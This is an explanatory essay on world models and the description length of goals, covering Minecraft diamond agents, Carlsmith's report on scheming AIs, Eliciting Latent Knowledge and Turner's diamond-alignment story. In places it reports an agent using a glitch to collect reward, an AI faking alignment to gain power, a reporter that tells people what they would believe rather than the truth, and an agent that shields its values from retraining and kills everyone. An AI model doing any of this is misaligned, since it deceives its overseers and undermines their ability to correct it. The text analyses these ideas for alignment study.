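No agent that people can build will run the world program, so practical agents use a learned model instead. This is usually a neural network that has learned from data how the agent's surroundings tend to change. It leaves out most of the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that which parts the model represents, and in how much detail, depends on what helps with prediction and decisions.

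A learned model has a longer description than the laws of physics but takes far fewer steps to run. The laws fit into about 16,000 bits but take an impossible number of steps to run, whereas a trained network can take billions of bits and give its predictions in a fraction of a second. The fitted formula for the forces between carbon atoms was a small example of this, since it was longer than the exact laws but far faster to run.

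A learned model also changes which description length matters for the goal. If the agent has a model anyway, the designer only has to add the information the model lacks. The length of that addition is the conditional complexity K(goal | model), the length of the shortest program that turns the model into a test for the goal. The model and the goal together can take billions of bits even if the goal adds only a few dozen. But a small conditional complexity means only that a short program exists, and somebody still has to find it.

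### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game set in a randomly generated world of blocks, each one metre wide. Its diamonds are deep underground, and a player has to make a series of tools before mining one. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Researchers have used the task for years to test learning agents, so there are real measurements for a goal like "get a diamond".

DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without recordings of human players or a hand-made series of lessons. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its three neural networks. The world model predicts what will happen after each action, the critic estimates how much reward will follow, and the actor chooses what to do. The actor and the critic learn from sequences of about 16 steps that the world model generates.

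The player earns 1 point the first time in each game that they obtain each of 12 items, starting with a log and ending with a diamond. They also gain a hundredth of a point for each heart of health restored and lose the same for each heart lost. Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps of play, but even at the end of training, only 0.4% of games produced one. The researchers had made the game easier. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the version published in *Nature* in 2025, mentions that blocks broke faster than normal and that the agent could craft items with single commands.

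*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game. It was trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and then inside its own world model. In the real game it received only the screen image and controlled a mouse and keyboard. It found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 games, each an hour long, while the same network without the training inside the world model found none.

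More recent agents receive their goal in words. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four copies of a general-purpose coding agent received one paragraph of instructions about the game, which told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, its final opponent. The agents weren't asked to get diamonds, but they had some within two hours, and they killed the dragon after 27 hours.

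| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 | Gemini 4 Argon team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 point for each of 12 items | Labelled events for 20 tasks | One paragraph of English |
| Size of model | 200 million parameters | 2 billion parameters | Undisclosed |
| Training data | 100 million steps of its own play | 2,541 hours of human play | General data, including a lot about Minecraft |
| Computation | 8.9 days on one graphics processor | 256 to 1,024 TPU chips for training | About $520 of model use for the run |
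| Diamonds | 0.4% of 30-minute games | 0.7% of 60-minute games | Within two hours, in a single run |

The success rates are not directly comparable, because the agents had different controls and saw different things. The Argon agents wrote programs for a software library that reports the name of every nearby block, including blocks behind solid rock. They also played on the Easy setting and died 605 times.

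### Why the reward is so short

At 16 bits per parameter, DreamerV3 takes 3.2 billion bits and Dreamer 4 takes 32 billion. The test for diamond is much shorter. Minecraft keeps an inventory of how many of each item the player holds, so the test in Python could be `inventory["diamond"]>0`, which has 22 characters, or 176 bits. There are over 400 kinds of item, and picking one of 400 takes 9 bits, so picking the 12 items in DreamerV3's reward takes about 108 bits.

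This test doesn't mention atoms, bonds or lattices, because a diamond in Minecraft isn't made of anything smaller. The game's programmers decided what counts as a diamond and gave it a name. A designer who writes a reward for Minecraft is therefore in the same position as the programmers of AIXI-atomic would be if the world consisted of classical atoms.

The label can still fail to match what it stands for. In the original version of the DreamerV3 task, the game ended as soon as the player broke a block of diamond ore. The diamond often hadn't reached the inventory by then, so the player got no reward despite succeeding. Hafner and colleagues removed the rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which an earlier agent trained on internet videos of Minecraft used a glitch to collect the reward for making a crafting table without producing one that worked. This lowered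 the agent's total score, since it couldn't make more advanced items without a working table. If the task had ended with the crafting table, the reward would not have discouraged using the glitch.

The goal takes only 9 bits to describe given the *game*, but Dreamer 4 practises inside a learned model, where the game's code isn't running and there is no inventory to look up. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained part of the network to predict, from the model's internal state, when the player has completed a task such as getting a diamond. The network learned this from event labels that came with the recordings, rather than being given a hand-written test.

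A learned model introduces new sources of error. Items in Dreamer 4's imagined inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time, so the agent could learn to produce an error that looks like a diamond. Hafner and colleagues took two precautions that probably help. They trained the model's predictions on ordinary play, because training mainly on successful recordings would make them too optimistic, and they penalised the agent for playing very differently from people.

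A very short goal can also be too hard to learn from. *ARM-FM* (2025) reports an experiment in a similar game where the only reward was for collecting a diamond. A standard learning method made negligible progress. A language model then generated a reward machine, a small diagram of stages with rewards for moving through them. With this, the same method learned to gather wood, stone, iron and diamond in order. Like the reward shaping described earlier, the longer description reduced the amount of searching the method had to do. Dreamer 4's designers gave it similar help when they tested it, by writing a list of 25 steps. Each step names one of 20 tasks, so the list takes about 125 bits, plus the bits needed to specify the number of repetitions.

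Minecraft is an odd place to trade a longer description for fewer steps of computation, because the game is already a fast simulation. Dreamer 4's world model produces 21 images a second on an expensive graphics processor, while an ordinary home computer runs the game at 20 steps a second. The learned model is also larger than the game. A learned model of Minecraft makes sense only as practice for fields such as robotics, where nobody has a fast and accurate simulator. Hafner and colleagues give this reason for learning from recordings.

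### Whether a short goal requires a large model

Some agents cannot do without a model of their environment, even though a model of 32 billion bits looks badly out of proportion to a goal of 9 bits. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves this for agents that are good at many different goals, including goals that take up to n stages. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out these probabilities approximately, even without seeing the environment.

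Suppose that pulling a lever releases a gem 30% of the time. We offer the agent a choice between getting at most k gems from the next 100 pulls and getting more than k. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" at around k = 30, so we can estimate the probability from the point where it switches. The error in this estimate falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pulls in the goal.

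A short program can carry out this procedure, so

K(recovered model) ≤ K(agent's policy) + c.

The agent's program is therefore at least about as long as the shortest description of the model that its choices reveal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the argument to agents that see only part of their environment.

This doesn't show that a single short goal requires a large model, because the proof assumes an agent that handles many goals. To get a diamond in one particular Minecraft world with no randomness, an agent could replay a recording of about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions without knowing anything else about the game. The bound is also on K, which ignores running time. If the environment has a short program, so does the recovered model, so the theorem is compatible with an agent that stores only 16,000 bits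 of physics and calculates everything else. Dreamer 4 needs billions of parameters because it has to act 20 times a second.

In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) asks a similar question about regulators, devices such as thermostats that keep something steady. He treats the world W and the regulator R as deterministic programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps, and measures the complexity of the world's output with the regulator on and off. The regulator is good if the output is simpler when it is on, and the difference in complexity is called the gap, Δ.

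Ruffini's definition of a model is much weaker than a simulation. The regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program makes the world's program shorter to describe. The number of bits saved is the mutual information,

M = K(W) − K(W | R),

up to a small correction. If shorter programs are more probable in advance, as in AIXI, then the probability of any particular pair (W, R), given the output, is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). With a gap of 900 bits and 880 bits of mutual information, for example, the limit is the constant divided by about a million. Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator and the world share little information.

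That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose a radio produces a million bits of random static, and a regulator silences it by pressing the off switch. The gap is then about a million bits. But the regulator's program might be only 100 bits long, so it can't share more than about 100 bits with anything. Ruffini's limit applies to each pair of regulator and static sequence, and it makes any particular sequence extremely improbable. However, the same button silences all of the roughly 2^1,000,000 possible sequences, and together these pairs are not improbable.

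The theorem also defines success as making the output simple, which is a different goal from making diamond. A universe filled with graphite could be as easy to describe as one filled with diamond.

### How many bits pick out a concept

An agent with a large model may already have a concept of diamond, for the same reason it has concepts of ice and glass. The goal then only has to point to that concept. If the model contains a numbered list of 2^n concepts, n bits are enough to specify any of them. No code can give all of them shorter names, because there are only 2^n − 1 strings with fewer than n bits. Identifying one concept takes 14 bits in a list of 10,000 and 19 bits in a list of 500,000.

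The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this arithmetic in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might pretend to be aligned during training to gain power later. One argument for expecting this assumes that training favours simple goals. The goal "follow instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way" seems complicated, and an AI that only pretends to have it could have a simpler one instead. Carlsmith asks how much simpler that goal would be.

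He starts by estimating the size of the concepts. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the network. A network that only pretends to be honest can't save even that much, because it has to understand honesty in order to fake it. The two networks differ instead in how many parameters they need to turn a concept they already have into a goal.

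To estimate how many parameters a pointer to a goal takes, Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts, about a million billion. Pointing to one of them takes at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, choosing the simplest possible goal instead of a typical one saves at most 50 of the model's trillion parameters, or one part in twenty billion. He thinks a saving this small probably wouldn't matter much, though he says the details are tricky and warns against relying heavily on the picture of concepts as a numbered list.

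A complicated concept doesn't need a longer pointer than a simple one, unless the list is ordered by complexity. Carlsmith's example puts "pleasure" at place 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, at place 125,355. In binary, the first number takes 4 bits and the second takes 17. That 13-bit difference is very small compared with the difference in length between definitions of the two concepts written from scratch. Similarly, full definitions of diamond and human values might differ in length by a factor of a million, while their pointers might differ by a few bits.

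Real networks don't come with a numbered list, so the pointer is longer. Researchers often look for a concept as a direction among the network's internal signals. If one layer has 4,096 signals and we store the direction with 16 bits for each, the pointer takes 65,536 bits, which is 13 times the length of the geometric test for diamond. Rounding the numbers would shorten it, but 50 bits is optimistic for this kind of pointer.

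Language models need less computation than the simulation because they have already learned which words go with which concepts. The original six-word goal, "Make as much diamond as possible", has 32 characters including spaces, so it takes 256 bits at 8 bits per character. The goal is short in this sense because the model supplies what an English speaker would know.

### Finding the diamond in the model

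A short pointer is useful only if it points to the right thing. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines this problem using the example of an AI that controls a vault's doors, cameras and robot arms to keep a diamond safe inside. A large network predicts what the cameras will show after each plan. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The network may well represent the theft, since that could help it predict other things, but its predicted video would still appear to show the diamond.

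The owners want to train a second program, the reporter, which reads the network's internal state and answers the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases where people know the answer. At least two reporters do perfectly on these cases:

- The direct translator finds what the network represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

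The two reporters disagree only when the video would fool people, and those cases can't be in the training data because people would label them wrongly. Adding more examples like those already in the data therefore doesn't help distinguish the two reporters.

Preferring the shorter reporter favors the direct translator if the network represents diamonds roughly as people do, because the translator then needs only a pointer, while the human simulator needs a model of human reasoning. But a more capable network may represent the world in unfamiliar terms, as in the ontology identification problem. The translation then gets longer, and at some point it exceeds the length of the human simulator, which stays about the same because people haven't changed.

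The comparison is even less favourable to the truthful reporter when the network has learned from human writing and already contains a good model of what people believe. The human simulator can then be a pointer to that model. The choice between a reporter that tells the truth and one that says what people would think may therefore depend on which of two short pointers is shorter, and there is no guarantee that it will be the truthful reporter's.

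A penalty on running time has a similar weakness. Imitating a person who studies a video for ten minutes could be much slower than reading off a fact the network has already calculated, so the penalty often favours the direct translator. But if the network represents the vault's contents only as a vast number of particles, finding the diamond among them could take longer than imitating a person who glances at the screen and says "yes". Levin complexity wouldn't reliably fix this either, because it counts a reporter that is a thousand times slower as only 10 bits worse, and a small difference in length could outweigh that.

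The diamond in the vault is easy in one respect, because everyone agrees on what the right answer would be. For a question such as "Would this be a good future?", it is even harder to distinguish a reporter that predicts human approval from one that reports what people would want if they had all the information in the network.

### Whether language models make human values cheap to state

Modern language models can discuss ethical questions in detail and usually predict which outcomes people would dislike. This has led to a dispute about the complexity of value. In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, Matthew Barnett argued that language models have made real progress on writing human values down. He imagines a function that takes a state of the world and returns a number for how good it is, and that people can understand and use in practice. A designer would then only have to get an AI to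 care about the function's output, instead of something enormously complicated, and a pointer to the function is short.

Barnett claimed that obtaining a function for evaluating outcomes used to look like a major obstacle, and that language models had brought us much closer to having one. He stressed that he was not accusing Yudkowsky of predicting that AI would fail to *understand* human values.

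Yudkowsky replied that his argument had always been about the complexity of what has to get inside the AI as its goal. A black box that evaluates outcomes perfectly might simplify some approaches, but it wouldn't reduce that complexity, and nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal. He also objected to connecting the function directly, because the function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI that experiments will discover that drugging the person or building a robot to press the button works just as well.

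Barnett was more optimistic. He thought that evaluating a plan is usually easier than coming up with one, and that people can use AI tools that have no goals of their own to check an AI's work and keep control of the rewards.

Much of the dispute is about two different quantities. Yudkowsky's thesis concerns K(values), which language models do not make smaller. Barnett's argument concerns K(values | model), which could be a few hundred bits even if K(values) is many billions, so both can be right. The probability that training will produce an agent with those values is a third quantity, and it depends on how training works as well as on the length of the goal's description.

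Another participant argued that if people had no control over which goal an AI ends up with, even a fairly simple goal would be very unlikely to appear by luck, since a particular string of N bits is one of 2^N. The complexity of human values would lower the odds further, but the lack of control would already make them very low. People evidently do have some control, because they routinely train networks to compute very complicated functions. This participant thought the main difficulty, if there is one, is getting such a function to serve as the AI's values.

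A language model's judgement also differs from the function that Barnett describes. Like the human simulator, a language model reads a description of an outcome and predicts what people would write about it. This works for most ordinary plans, because people would judge them correctly. As with any fixed utility function, it is less reliable when an agent searches for the highest-scoring plan. A prompt of a few hundred bits is therefore a convincing upper bound on the length of "what people would say is good", but a less convincing one for what they actually value.

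### Training an agent to value diamonds

An alternative to pointing at a concept is to train an agent until the concept guides what it does. Alex Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, describes how this might work for diamonds. He presents it as a plausible story and not as a prediction, and expects many of the details to be wrong. In outline:

1. Train a large network to predict images and text, with more material about diamonds than usual, so that it forms a concept of diamond similar to the human one.
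2. Teach it to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.
3. Reward it for approaching diamonds. Replace the diamond with other objects in some trials, and penalise it for approaching those.
4. Give it harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, with a diamond at the end of each.

Turner expects step 3 to strengthen a simple rule of going towards any nearby diamond. The rule uses the network's existing concept of a diamond, so nobody needs to say which arrangements of atoms count. An agent with this rule would seek typical diamonds, and questions about adamantane or BC8 wouldn't come up. As the agent gets cleverer, diamonds keep appearing whenever it earns a reward, so training keeps strengthening the same concept. Eventually the agent understands its own training and protects its interest in diamonds, because losing that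 interest would lead to fewer diamonds.

The number of trials needn't be large in principle. A yes-or-no trial can exclude at most about half of the remaining concepts, so picking out one concept among 2^50 takes at least 50 trials. Trials with glass, quartz and other shiny objects would exclude many of the wrong concepts. But no number of trials can distinguish two concepts that agree in every trial. "Diamond" and "whatever the trainers believe is a diamond" are such a pair unless the trainers include fakes that they know about, and even then the agent could learn to value anything that would fool them. Turner answers that the network probably has few concepts that separate the trials so neatly, and that at this early stage it isn't clever enough to think about its trainers. This is plausible, but it depends on how real networks learn, which can't be determined from the story.

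Turner also aims for less than a diamond maximiser like Yudkowsky's. He wants an agent that makes a lot of diamonds, and he thinks training one to maximise a single quantity would be extremely hard and unnatural. The agent in his story has other interests, including power, games and a little human approval. The story counts as a success even though the agent kills everyone, because Turner chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values.

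His essay ends with open questions, including how to make sure that the agent forms the concept of diamond at all, and what happens to its values when its picture of the world changes. For example, an agent that has learned to want to be near diamonds may at first believe it is a robot. If it later finds out that it is a program running on thousands of computers in different places, it is no longer clear what "near" means.
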